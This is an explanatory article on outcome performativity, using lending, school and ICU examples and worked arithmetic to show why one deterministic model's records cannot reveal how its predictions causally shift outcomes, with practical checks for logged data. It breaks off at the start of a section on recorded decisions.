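# Why data from a single deployed model cannot reveal how its predictions causally shift outcomes

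## How a prediction can change the outcome it predicts

A predictive model takes recorded information about a person or case, called the features (X), and returns a prediction (Ŷ) of a future outcome (Y), such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Most of the theory behind such models assumes that the prediction does not affect the outcome. That assumption is reasonable for rain but less reasonable for people, because a bank, school or hospital usually asks for a prediction in order to act on it. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) introduced the term outcome performativity for cases where issuing a prediction changes the outcome but not the features. Anyone who wants to replace a model in such a case needs to know how large the change is, and often cannot learn this from the records of a single model.

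### Lending, schools and hospitals

In the standard example, a bank scores a loan applicant as likely to default and charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk. The higher payments cause some borrowers to fall behind who would have managed a cheaper loan. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) likens this to a self-fulfilling prophecy and cites *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) for the mechanism. Manso modelled firms, not consumers. In his model, a firm's rating determines the interest on its debt, the interest affects when the owners prefer to default, and the rating agency aims to match its ratings to the resulting probability of default. More than one set of ratings can be accurate. If the agency rates generously, interest stays low and few defaults follow, so the generous ratings are accurate. Harsh ratings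 can also be accurate, because they raise interest and lead to more defaults. In Manso's base case, expected bankruptcy losses are about 10% of the firm's asset value under the harsh ratings and almost nothing under the generous ones.

The argument so far is theoretical, but an experiment has tested the second half of the chain, from interest rate to default, among ordinary borrowers. Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, analysed an experiment in which a large Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 cardholders to annual rates between 15% and 45% for 26 months. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, from a base of 19%. Central bank regulators had expected a drop of 8.6 points, and among the newest borrowers the cut had no effect on default. A score can therefore affect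 default through the interest rate, but it has to change the rate a lot before many people default because of it.

A prediction can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses a small lending model in which the prediction decides whether an applicant gets a loan. The loan may raise the chance of default by adding to the borrower's debts, or lower it by supplying cash. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) describe an applicant whom a bank rejects because it predicts insolvency, and who then becomes insolvent because they did not get the loan.

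Many US school districts use early warning systems, which estimate each student's chance of graduating so that the district can direct help to the students at risk. If the help works, those students graduate, and the model that flagged them looks wrong. Kim and Perdomo use this case to argue that accuracy becomes a paradoxical notion when a prediction is meant to defeat itself. The same prediction could also help to fulfill itself, depending on what the school does with the score. Psychologists speak of a Pygmalion effect when high expectations lead to better performance, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues count it among the documented cases of predictions that affect outcomes. Similarly, a teacher who reads "unlikely to graduate" and starts to expect less of a student might help to bring that result about.

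Predictions in medical triage can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that helps to decide who gets ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant, so the doctors withhold the treatment and the patient dies. When the developers retrain the model on the new records, predicted survival for such patients drops to zero. The paper's opposite example is an alert that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in a patient with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the alert is recorded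 as a false alarm.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example that, like the previous two, is constructed. A hospital reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. Their survival gets worse, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model still separates long survivors from short ones very well. A model can therefore harm patients without losing accuracy, and the sepsis alert shows that a model can also lose accuracy by helping them.

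Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never yield valid economic forecasts, because an authoritative public forecast changes the behaviour it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the reply made in 1954 by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and by Herbert Simon, writing about elections. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the published forecast without any jumps, then a graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, and a forecast at that point comes true after publication. Some critics cited in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) thought that social reactions are rarely so smooth and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. The problem entered machine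 learning in 2020, when Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues proposed a framework in which the choice of model changes the data it is then applied to. The economists had studied a single public forecast of an aggregate, whereas in this framework a model makes a separate prediction for each individual. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that algorithms can efficiently find predictions that come true, even where reactions jump. He also showed that such predictions can match the outcomes they cause while explaining none of the variation between people, which makes them nearly useless.

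### The causal diagram and the function M

The causal diagram for outcome performativity has three arrows. One runs from the features to the outcome, since a borrower with a low income is more likely to default at any given interest rate. Another runs from the features to the prediction, since the model computes the prediction from them. The third, which ordinary supervised learning leaves out, runs from the prediction to the outcome. The features therefore have both a direct effect on the outcome and an indirect effect through the prediction.

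The effect of the prediction is the change in the expected outcome of a case with given features when someone sets the prediction to another value. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues express it through a function of two arguments:

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

E is an average over many cases, and the bar means "among cases where". The do(·) notation comes from Judea Pearl's causal theory and marks an intervention, in which someone sets the prediction to ŷ regardless of what the model would have issued for those features. This deletes the arrow from features to prediction in the diagram and leaves the other two in place. So M(x, ŷ) is the average outcome for cases with features x if they all received the prediction ŷ. Comparing M(x, 20) with M(x, 10) gives the effect of raising the prediction from 10 to 20 for those cases.

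### A lending example with numbers

Take a lender that records a single feature x, the baseline default risk of an applicant in percentage points. It is the default rate that applicants of this kind would have if the lender issued a prediction of zero and charged the interest that goes with it. A higher prediction brings a higher interest rate, and each predicted point adds half a point of default:

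Y = x + 0.5ŷ + noise

The noise stands for everything else that happens to borrowers, and it averages out to zero. A single loan either defaults or does not, so Y is 100 or 0 for one borrower, and the formula describes the average over many similar borrowers. With baseline risks up to 50, the rates stay between 0 and 100. In this example, M(x, ŷ) = x + 0.5ŷ.

The lender's deployed model predicts ŷ = 2x. Applicants with x = 10 get a prediction of 20 and default at a rate of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The model is exactly right at this and every other value of x, because x + 0.5 × 2x = 2x. This match is the point on the diagonal from the 1954 argument. The recent literature would call the model stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. But the prediction causes half of the default rate at x = 10.

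The example uses a strong effect, half a percentage point of default per point of predicted risk, to keep the arithmetic easy. In the experiment that Castellanos and colleagues analysed, a 30-point difference in interest rates changed the default rate by 2.5 points. At that ratio, a lender would have to add six percentage points of interest for every point of predicted risk to produce the effect in the example.

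The do(·) means setting a prediction without also selecting for the features that would normally lead to it. Applicants who actually receive a prediction of 20 default at a rate of 20. If we take applicants with x = 5, for whom the deployed model would predict 10, and set their prediction to 20 by hand, their default rate becomes M(5, 20) = 5 + 10 = 15. Both groups have a prediction of 20, so the five-point difference comes from their baseline risk, which differs because selecting applicants who received a certain prediction also selects for the features that led to it.

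Suppose next that the lender is considering a candidate model, which would issue ŷ = x and so offer cheaper loans. Someone who knew M could work out the consequences before any applicant received a new score. At x = 10 the candidate predicts 10, and M(10, 10) = 15. Default would fall from 20 to 15, and the candidate would underpredict it by five points. Repeating the calculation for each applicant and averaging the results gives the default rate of the whole loan book under the candidate.

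The relation between features and outcome cannot substitute for M, because it changes with the model while M stays the same. The default rate is 2x under the deployed model but would be 1.5x under the candidate. A lender who learned "twice the baseline" from past loans and applied it to the candidate would expect 20 defaults per hundred at x = 10 and get 15. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, for linear effects like this one, the resulting loss grows with the strength of the effect and with the distance between the two models' predictions.

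Knowing M would also reveal a choice between accurate predictions and fewer defaults, which a single accuracy score does not show. At x = 10, the only prediction that comes true is 20. A prediction of 0 leads to the fewest defaults, but the default rate is then 10, so the forecast is ten points too low and the lender charges too little for the risk. Kim and Perdomo call the two aims forecasting and steering. They point out that the true outcome probabilities for every pair of features and prediction determine the best prediction for either aim, or for any mixture of them.

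### What the set-up assumes

Putting a candidate model's predictions into M gives the right answer only if four assumptions hold. The first is that the prediction does not change the features. An applicant's x remains 10 whatever score the model gives. This is plausible when the features describe the past. In a heart disease example from Perdomo, a risk score may change a patient's treatment and habits, and through them the chance of disease, but it cannot change the patient's age or past smoking. The assumption excludes people who change their features to get a better score, a problem studied separately as strategic classification. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of bank customers who change their payment patterns because they know a model uses them. In strategic classification, the features usually change while their relation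 to the outcome stays fixed, which is the reverse of outcome performativity. The distinction is somewhat less clear for repeat borrowers, because a default that an expensive first loan helped cause will be part of the credit history on the second application.

The model must also affect the outcome only through its prediction. If the deployed model and a candidate both give an applicant a score of 20, that applicant's chance of default must be the same under both. A lender that introduces a new model and a new table of interest rates together breaks this assumption, because a score of 20 now leads to a different interest rate and the 0.5 in the formula no longer applies.

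There must also be no spillovers, meaning that one person's prediction must not affect another person's outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the school example meets this condition only while the district has enough money, since otherwise helping one student may leave less help for the next. Route planners violate it because a driver's travel time depends on the routes recommended to other drivers. With spillovers, changing one applicant's score is a different intervention from replacing the model for everyone, and M as defined here describes only the first.

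Finally, the recorded features must include every common cause of the prediction and the outcome. Suppose a loan officer met the applicants and raised the score when something seemed off. If the officer's hunches were at all accurate, high scores would tend to go to applicants with problems missing from the records, and the score would seem to cause defaults that would have happened anyway. The diagram in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' paper is stricter. Its model uses only features that cause the outcome, and the paper leaves other kinds of features to future work. The lending example has no hidden common cause because the deployed model computes its prediction from x alone.

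## Why one model's records fit many different effects

To predict what a candidate model would do, the lender needs to know M. Suppose that for every past loan it recorded the applicant's features, the deployed model's prediction, and whether the borrower defaulted. In an approach that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call predicting from predictions, the lender would use these records to train an outcome model, which forecasts the outcome from both the features and the issued prediction, and then replace the old predictions with the candidate's. This approach fails for this lender because the deployed model is deterministic, meaning that it always issues the same prediction for the same features.

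### Four rules that fit the same loans

Every past applicant with x = 10 received a prediction of 20, every applicant with x = 20 received 40, and so on. On all the lender's records, ŷ equals 2x. Suppose the lender looks for a rule of the form ax + bŷ, where a is the direct effect of the features and b is the effect of the prediction. For a past loan, this rule forecasts ax + b × 2x, which is (a + 2b)x. The observed default rate is 2x, so every rule with a + 2b = 2 fits the records perfectly. Here are four of them, applied to an applicant with x = 10:

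| Rule | Effect of one predicted point | Forecast under the deployed model (ŷ = 20) | Forecast under the candidate (ŷ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.5ŷ | +0.5 | 20 | 15 |
| 2x | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| ŷ | +1 | 20 | 10 |
| 3x − 0.5ŷ | −0.5 | 20 | 25 |

The true rule is x + 0.5ŷ. If it were 2x, the scores would have no effect on defaults. If it were ŷ, baseline risk would affect defaults only through the scores. If it were 3x − 0.5ŷ, a high score would make default less likely, as might happen if the lender responded to high scores with smaller loans or closer contact.

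The four rules all match the past loan data, but they predict different default rates under the candidate model. Depending on which rule it uses, the lender will expect the default rate at x = 10 to stay at 20, fall to 15 or 10, or rise to 25. A lender that used 3x − 0.5ŷ would reject the candidate model because it expected more defaults, when the model would actually prevent some.

Infinitely many other rules fit. On past loans ŷ − 2x is always zero, so the lender could add any multiple of it to the true rule without changing the fit. The rule x + 0.5ŷ + c(ŷ − 2x) forecasts 15 − 10c for this applicant under the candidate, which can be any number, depending on c. The multiplier c can also vary with x and ŷ, so many curved rules fit too. *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, Perotte and Ranganath, 2021) gives a very similar example, in which the outcome is the sum of two quantities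 that are always equal, so any two coefficients that add up to 2 fit the data.

### Why more loans do not help

More loans would make the observed default rate more precise. With 1,000 loans at x = 10, the standard error of a 20% default rate is about 1.3 percentage points, and with a million loans it is 0.04 points. But the lender would only learn more precisely that a + 2b is 2, not how that total divides between a and b. Loans to applicants with other values of x do not help either, because the deployed model predicted 2x for all of them.

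Testing on records held out from training, the usual safeguard in machine learning, cannot distinguish the four rules either. They make the same forecast for every held-out loan, so they score the same on any measure of accuracy.

Comparing borrowers with high and low scores fails too, because their baseline risks differ as well as their scores. Gower-Winter and Krempl point out that if a statistical test for outcome performativity compares the outcomes that followed one predictor's different predictions, it can at most detect that the outcomes differ, not that the predictions caused the difference.

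Records have coverage, which statisticians call overlap or positivity, when cases with the same features received different predictions. The lender's records lack coverage. Every applicant with x = 10 received a prediction of 20, so the lender can't compare them with applicants who had the same x but received a different prediction.

The same gap appears in studies of air pollution. Zhang, Chen and Giessing (2024), in *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition*, note that pollution can vary a lot between regions but little within a small area. People in the same place then have nearly the same exposure, which makes the effect of pollution hard to separate from that of place. In their simplest example, the exposure T always equals a background variable S. The outcome rules T + 2S and 2T + S both equal 3S in the data, but a one-unit increase in exposure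 adds twice as much to the outcome under the second rule.

### How the fitting method picks an answer

When many rules fit equally well, most software still returns one of them. The choice depends on how the method breaks ties, which has nothing to do with lending.

scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, a chapter in the user guide of a popular Python library for machine learning, contains some tiny data sets with two identical input columns. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared errors, gives each column a coefficient of 0.5. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients and also treats the columns equally. A version of the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients, gives one column 0.6 and the other 0. The guide warns that when several columns are correlated, the lasso is "likely to pick one of these at random".

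Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so when several solutions fit equally well, the software needs another rule for choosing one. NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work, documents that its least-squares routine returns the solution with the smallest norm, which means the smallest sum of squared coefficients. According to *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), ridge regression approaches the same solution as the penalty shrinks to zero. So does gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind most machine learning, when it fits a linear model and starts with all coefficients at zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also derives both results, for a version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

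For the lender, a² + b² is smallest on the line a + 2b = 2 when a is 0.4 and b is 0.8. The software would report an effect of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and would forecast 12 instead of 15 for x = 10 under the candidate. A lasso with a very light penalty would set a to 0 and b to almost 1, since that gives the smallest sum of absolute values, and would forecast about 10.

These answers even depend on the units. Suppose the lender stores x as a fraction, 0.10 instead of 10, but keeps ŷ in percentage points. The coefficient on x must then be a hundred times as large to contribute the same amount to the forecast, so the smallest-norm solution puts almost no weight on x and forecasts a default rate of 10 under the candidate. If the lender instead stores ŷ as a fraction and x in percentage points, the solution puts almost no weight on ŷ and forecasts 20 from the same loan data. On the NumPy mailing list,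 Chuck (2018) called the smallest-norm solution "pretty useless" in practice because it depends on the scaling of the columns.

Analysts often avoid the problem of units by dividing each column by its standard deviation. In the lending example, least squares on the rescaled columns gives the true values, a = 1 and b = 0.5, but only by luck, because with these columns the method always splits the observed slope evenly between the features and the prediction. If the true rule were 2x, with no effect from the prediction, the lender would have the same records and the method would still give an effect of 0.5.

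### The general proof

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the problem does not depend on the example's linear form. Their result concerns whether M is identifiable. They define M as identifiable if every function that satisfies the stated assumptions and equals M at all the pairs of features and prediction in the data also equals M at all other pairs. The definition ignores sample size, so if M is not identifiable, collecting more data of the same kind will not help.

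Their Proposition 3 states that M is not identifiable from the data of a single deterministic model, as long as predictions have some effect on outcomes and more than one prediction is possible. The proof constructs a rival to M. Let f(x) be the prediction that the deployed model issues for features x, and define

h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x))

The function h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)) replaces its second input, ŷ, with the deployed model's prediction, f(x). In every record ŷ already equals f(x), so h and M give the same values and fit the data equally well.

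h and M differ on some predictions that f does not make. Suppose the expected outcome for a case with features x depends on the prediction. Then there is another prediction, ŷ′, for which M(x, ŷ′) differs from M(x, f(x)). But h(x, ŷ′) still equals M(x, f(x)), so if a new model issued ŷ′ for this case, M would forecast the outcome correctly and h would not. Since h and M match on all the data but differ on the new model's prediction, the data cannot determine which of them is right.

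In the lending example, substituting 2x for ŷ turns h(x, ŷ) into x + 0.5 × 2x, or 2x, which is the rule with no effect. The construction always produces such a rule, so the records of one deterministic model are always consistent with the claim that its predictions change nothing. If critics accused the lender of causing defaults, it could reply that it had only foreseen them, and nobody could refute this from the loan records alone. The critics could also argue that the scores explain all the defaults, since ŷ fits the records just as well as 2x.

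The proof works only if h satisfies the analyst's assumptions. Proposition 3 does not restrict the shape of M, and an assumption that excluded h and every other rival would make M identifiable. Assuming that M is linear is not enough for this lender, because the rival 2x is also linear. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call identifiability an important practical obstacle to learning from observational data. Most deployed models are deterministic, so the conditions of Proposition 3 often hold.

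### One equation for two slopes

Calculus gives another way to see the problem. When x rises slightly, the default rate under the deployed model changes for two reasons: the applicants are riskier, and their predictions are higher. The chain rule adds the two contributions:

total slope = direct slope + effect × f′(x)

The total slope is how fast the observed default rate rises with x, and f′(x) is how fast the issued prediction rises with x. The lender can measure both, and in the example both are 2. The direct slope, a, and the effect, b, are unknown, so the lender has one equation, 2 = a + 2b, for two unknowns. A similar equation holds at every other value of x, but if the effect can differ between low-risk and high-risk applicants, each new equation adds two new unknowns.

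Recording more features does not let the lender determine the effect of the prediction. Suppose the model uses income and debt in place of a single risk figure. The records then provide two total slopes, which give two equations, but there are three unknowns: a direct slope for income, a direct slope for debt, and the effect of the prediction. Each further feature adds one equation and one unknown, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations.

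The extra features provide some information about the direct effects. Two applicants can have different incomes and debts but the same score, because a higher income offsets a larger debt. If the applicants with higher incomes and larger debts default more often than those with lower incomes and smaller debts, or less often, the score cannot explain the difference. But since the comparison holds the score fixed, it provides no information about how a different score would affect defaults.

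An additional assumption can supply the missing equation. Puli and colleagues study a related problem in genetics, estimating how genetic variants affect disease. Ancestry influences both the variants and the disease, and researchers estimate ancestry from the same variants. Puli and colleagues assume that, with ancestry held fixed, changing the variants in the direction that changes the ancestry estimate fastest does not affect the disease. For a lender with one feature, the analogous assumption is that baseline risk has no direct effect on default. The equations then have a single solution, the rule ŷ, but in the example this solution is wrong. The lender could not detect the mistake from the records, because ŷ fits them perfectly.

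### What remains identifiable

The data still identify the average outcome at the deployed model's own predictions, M(x, f(x)). Zhang and colleagues describe the general case, in which the background variables fully determine the treatment and the data identify the average outcome only on the surface where the treatment has the value those variables produce. For the lender, this surface is the line ŷ = 2x, where all the rules that fit the data give a default rate of 2x.

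This is enough for several ordinary tasks. The lender can forecast defaults among new applicants as long as it keeps the model and nothing else changes. It can also check whether the model's predictions come true, and it can partly evaluate a candidate model that changes only some of the scores. For example, if a candidate keeps the prediction of 2x for applicants with baseline risks up to 30 and lowers it for the rest, past loans provide the default rates only for the first group.

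The lender can also combine the equation a + 2b = 2 with evidence from elsewhere. If an experiment on similar borrowers showed that b was 0.5, then a would be 1, and the lender would know the whole rule. An error in the experimental estimate would carry over to a, because raising b by 0.1 lowers a by 0.2.

### The error from ignoring the prediction

Many organisations do not store the predictions they issue, or do not use them in later analysis. They forecast the outcome from the features alone, which for the lender means using 2x. Proposition 1 in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' paper gives the size of the resulting error when the model changes. It assumes an effect of constant strength α (0.5 in the lending example) on top of a direct effect g(x), which can have any shape:

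Y = g(x) + αŷ + noise

While the deployed model f is in use, the best forecast from the features alone is g(x) + αf(x). After a switch to a new model, f_new, the average outcome is g(x) + αf_new(x). The direct effect appears in both expressions and cancels, so the old forecast is off by α(f(x) − f_new(x)). Squaring this and averaging over all cases gives

added squared error = α² × average of (f(x) − f_new(x))²

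The noise adds the same amount to the squared error under both models, so it cancels in the difference. The proposition also covers other loss functions. If the curvature of the loss always lies between μ and γ, the added loss is between μ/2 and γ/2 times the right-hand side. Squared error has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so both bounds equal the right-hand side, which gives the formula above.

In the lending example, the two models' predictions at x = 10 are 20 and 10. The formula gives 0.5² × 10² = 25, the square of the five-point gap between the forecast of 20 and the true rate of 15. The error is larger over the whole loan book because the two models differ more for riskier applicants. If baseline risks are spread evenly between 0 and 50, the average squared error is about 208, a typical error of about 14 percentage points.

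Doubling either the strength of the effect or the distance between the models quadruples the squared error. The error is zero only if predictions have no effect or the two models make the same predictions. The lender can calculate the distance between the models before deploying the candidate by running both on past applicants. But it cannot calculate the strength of the effect, α, from its records, so it knows how the error depends on the effect but not how large the error will be.

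### When including the prediction makes forecasts worse

In a simulation based on US Census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that adding the issued prediction to the inputs can do harm.

The researchers used 195,665 records from California in 2018, with features such as age, occupation and education, and income as the outcome. The features were real, but the researchers generated the predictions and outcomes so that they would know the true effect. Each outcome was a weighted sum of the person's features, plus α times the prediction, plus random noise. The weights came from a linear regression on the real incomes.

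The deployed model was a deterministic linear model fitted to the same incomes, so its predictions were practically equal to the weighted sum. For the new model, the researchers randomly shuffled the incomes among the people before fitting, which made its predictions very different. They then trained two linear forecasters on data from the deployed model, one with the prediction as an input and one without, and tested both on the outcomes that the new model would produce.

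The forecaster that takes the prediction as an input, which is an outcome model in the sense used above, learned the rule (1 + α)Ŷ. This rule fits the training data as well as the true one. The true average outcome is S + αŶ, where S is the weighted sum of the features, and under the deployed model S equals Ŷ, so the average outcome is (1 + α)Ŷ. But the learned rule's coefficient on Ŷ includes the features' entire effect as well as the prediction's own. The rule corresponds to the rule ŷ in the lending example.

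Under the new model, S and Ŷ are no longer equal, and the two forecasters go wrong by different amounts:

| | Average outcome under the new model | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | S + αf_new | – |
| Forecast with the prediction | (1 + α)f_new | distance between f_new and S |
| Forecast without the prediction | (1 + α)S | α times the distance between f_new and S |

Since S is also what the deployed model would have predicted, the distance between f_new and S is the distance between the two models. The outcome model's error is as large as this distance, however strong the effect is. Proposition 1 implies that the forecaster without the prediction makes only α times that error. Leaving the prediction out is therefore better when α is below 1, and the same formulas imply that it would be worse when α is above 1. If predictions had no effect, the forecaster without them would make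 no error beyond the noise, while the outcome model's income forecast would still shift with every change in the prediction.

The lending example gives the same result if the two models are swapped. Suppose the lender had deployed ŷ = x and was considering a switch to ŷ = 2x. The default rate in its records would be 1.5x. A forecaster like the one in the simulation would learn 1.5ŷ if given the prediction and 1.5x if not. For an applicant with x = 10 and a new prediction of 20, it would forecast a default rate of 30 with the prediction and 15 without it. The true rate would be 20, so the first forecast would be off by ten points and the second by five.

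The paper does not explain why the outcome model learned this rule and not one of the many others that fit the training data. A likely reason is the way the software chooses among rules that fit equally well. The paper uses a standard linear regression from scikit-learn. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LinearRegression*, this is a wrapper around a least-squares routine from SciPy. That routine returns the solution with the smallest norm. If income is in dollars, a rule based on the features needs coefficients of hundreds or thousands of dollars for each year of age or step in education. The prediction is also in dollars, so its coefficient only has to be 1 + α. The smallest-norm solution therefore puts nearly all the weight on the prediction.

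The simulation's errors are larger than most lenders should expect, because its new model was deliberately chosen to be very different from the deployed one. A modest update would reduce both errors in the same proportion, so for α below 1 the forecaster without the prediction would still do better. Including the prediction does harm because the features determine it exactly in the training data. In experiments that broke this link, for instance by adding random noise to the deployed model's predictions, including the prediction improved the forecasts.

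## Checking whether existing records can answer the question

Few real logs are as clean as the lender's. Companies update their models, staff overrule scores, and some systems deliberately add random noise, so cases with the same features may have received different predictions. Before fitting an outcome model, anyone who holds such a log can check which columns it contains, then whether predictions varied between similar cases, and why.

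### What the log must contain

| Item | What the analyst loses without it |
|---|---|
| Prediction as issued | The effect of the prediction cannot be estimated at all |
| Model version | An update looks like unexplained variation in the predictions |
| All inputs, as they stood when the model ran | Cases that looked different to the model may look alike to the analyst |
| Any random draw, with its probabilities | Deliberate randomness looks the same as an override or an error |
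| Decision taken on the prediction | A score that nobody used looks the same as one that changed the loan |
| Date | A recession or a new table of interest rates looks like an effect of the model |

Public data usually can't answer the question because, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note, benchmark datasets rarely include the predictions that were in use. An analyst who has the model and its inputs can try to recompute the predictions, but the results may differ from what people saw. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers who screen reports of child neglect see a risk score for each case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a glitch that made the tool display some misestimated scores. Recomputing those scores would give the ones the tool should have shown rather than the ones the workers reacted to.

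Stored inputs can be wrong too. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that chose articles for MSN's news site. Separate processes could update features such as a user's browsing history, so the stored values were not always the ones the system had used. Editors sometimes locked a story in place, and a typical log would then record only the editors' choice. The system therefore writes its record when it makes each decision, includes the probability of the chosen action, and adds the outcome later.

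That probability matters because if a lender issues a given prediction to one applicant in twenty, each of those applicants has to represent twenty. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) offers a method for logs that don't record the probabilities. The analyst estimates them and also fits a model of the outcomes. With enough data, the answer is right if either the estimated probabilities or the outcome model is correct. The method does not help with a deterministic model, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

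Missing outcomes can also bias the analysis. A default can occur in the third month of a loan, but full repayment is certain only at the end. An analyst who keeps only the loans with a known result will therefore overstate the default rate among recent loans. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by waiting the same length of time for every outcome. Rejected applicants never have a repayment outcome, a problem known as selective labelling.

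### Measuring how much the predictions varied

If the model still exists, the quickest test is to run it again on the stored inputs. If its output always matches the original predictions, the model was deterministic and its records have no coverage. A log that spans several versions needs this test for each version.

If the deployed model is no longer available, the analyst can train a new model to predict the recorded predictions from the features, then check its errors on held-out cases. For the lender, these errors would be zero because ŷ is always 2x. The new model has to be flexible, because a straight line fitted to a curved scoring formula leaves errors even when the features completely determine every score.

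Any remaining variation must also include past cases with the same features that received roughly the prediction the candidate model would issue. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), which is about learning from logged decisions, measures violations of this requirement with the support divergence, the share of the new system's choices that had no chance of occurring under the old one, averaged over all cases. For the lender's candidate, ŷ = x, the share is 100%, because x and 2x differ for everyone with a baseline risk above zero. For a candidate that changes only the scores of applicants with baseline risks above 30, it is 40% if risks are spread evenly between 0 and 50.

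Analysts can see the gaps in a scatterplot when the data have only one or two features. With more features, they can check whether each case lies within the range of the cases that received the other treatment, so that they interpolate rather than extrapolate. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of deaths from sepsis, notes that data with many features rarely pass either check.

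*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) explains why coverage becomes scarcer as the number of features grows. The paper considers a treatment with two values, which for the lender could be a high or a low score. If every applicant had at least a 10% chance of each score, nobody could use the features to guess applicants' scores with more than 90% accuracy, because even the most predictable applicant would get the unexpected score at least one time in ten. But every feature that carries new information about the score makes guessing easier. Enough of them would push the accuracy past 90%, which means some applicants would have less than a 10% chance of getting one of the scores.

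The same assumption limits how much the two groups can differ. If the groups are equally large and the features are uncorrelated, D'Amour and colleagues' bound on the gap between the group means, averaged over p features, is 2.67/√p standard deviations. That is 0.84 with ten features, 0.27 with a hundred and 0.08 with a thousand. The bound is looser when the features are strongly correlated. Extra features don't make the assumption harder to meet if they are unrelated to who gets which score.

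The analyst can use the limit on accuracy as a simple diagnostic. If a classifier predicts whether held-out cases received high or low scores with 97% accuracy, some applicants had at most a 3% chance of getting one of the two scores. Analysts often respond by discarding the cases without coverage, but this can remove most of the data, and the estimate then describes only the remaining cases unless the effect is the same for everyone. D'Amour and colleagues show that at 97% accuracy, no more than 30% of cases (3% divided by 10%) can have at least a 10% chance of each score. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 10%.

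### False coverage from a dropped feature

An analyst could get coverage by using fewer features, but this brings back the problem of common causes. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that including more features usually makes a hidden common cause less likely but also makes the treatment more predictable.

Suppose the lender's baseline risk x depends on income and on whether the applicant has ever missed a payment. At a certain income, applicants with a clean history have x = 10 and those with a missed payment have x = 20. The deployed model still predicts 2x, so it predicts 20 for the first group and 40 for the second, and their default rates match these predictions.

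Now suppose the analyst's table contains income but not payment history. Applicants who look identical in the table have predictions of 20 and 40, so the data appear to have coverage. Those with the higher prediction default 20 points more often, so the analyst concludes that each predicted point adds a full point of default. The true effect is half a point, which accounts for ten of the 20 points. The other ten come from the higher baseline risk of people who have missed a payment. For the candidate ŷ = x, the analyst would forecast default rates of 10 and 20, but the true rates would be 15 and 30.

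The analyst would have found an effect of 1 whatever the true effect was. The deployed model's predictions match the observed default rates, so among applicants with the same income, the default rate rises by one percentage point for each percentage point increase in the prediction.

The analyst can fix this by putting every feature the model used back into the reconstruction. Here the variation disappears once payment history is included. If an outside vendor computes the score from inputs it does not share, the analyst cannot run this test and has no reason to trust the variation. Overwritten inputs can cause the same error, because an applicant whose income has risen since being scored will seem to have an oddly high score. Variation from a dropped input is valid only if that input affects the outcome only through the prediction.

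Human overrides cause the same problem as a dropped feature, except that nobody recorded the feature. Suppose a loan officer raises the score from 20 to 30 for some applicants with a recorded x of 10 because they seem evasive, and their real baseline risk is 14. They default at a rate of 14 + 0.5 × 30 = 29, compared with 20 for other applicants with the same x. Dividing the nine-point difference in default rates by the ten-point difference in scores gives an estimated effect of 0.9, when the true effect is 0.5. If the officer's hunches were unrelated to risk, the rate would be 25 and the estimate would be correct. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that call workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong, so their judgement did carry information. An analyst should therefore assume that overrides are related to the outcome until there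 is evidence that they are not.

### When a decision carries the whole effect

A risk score usually affects a borrower only because someone acts on it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that if the whole effect passes through a recorded decision, random variation in the decision can substitute for variation in the prediction.

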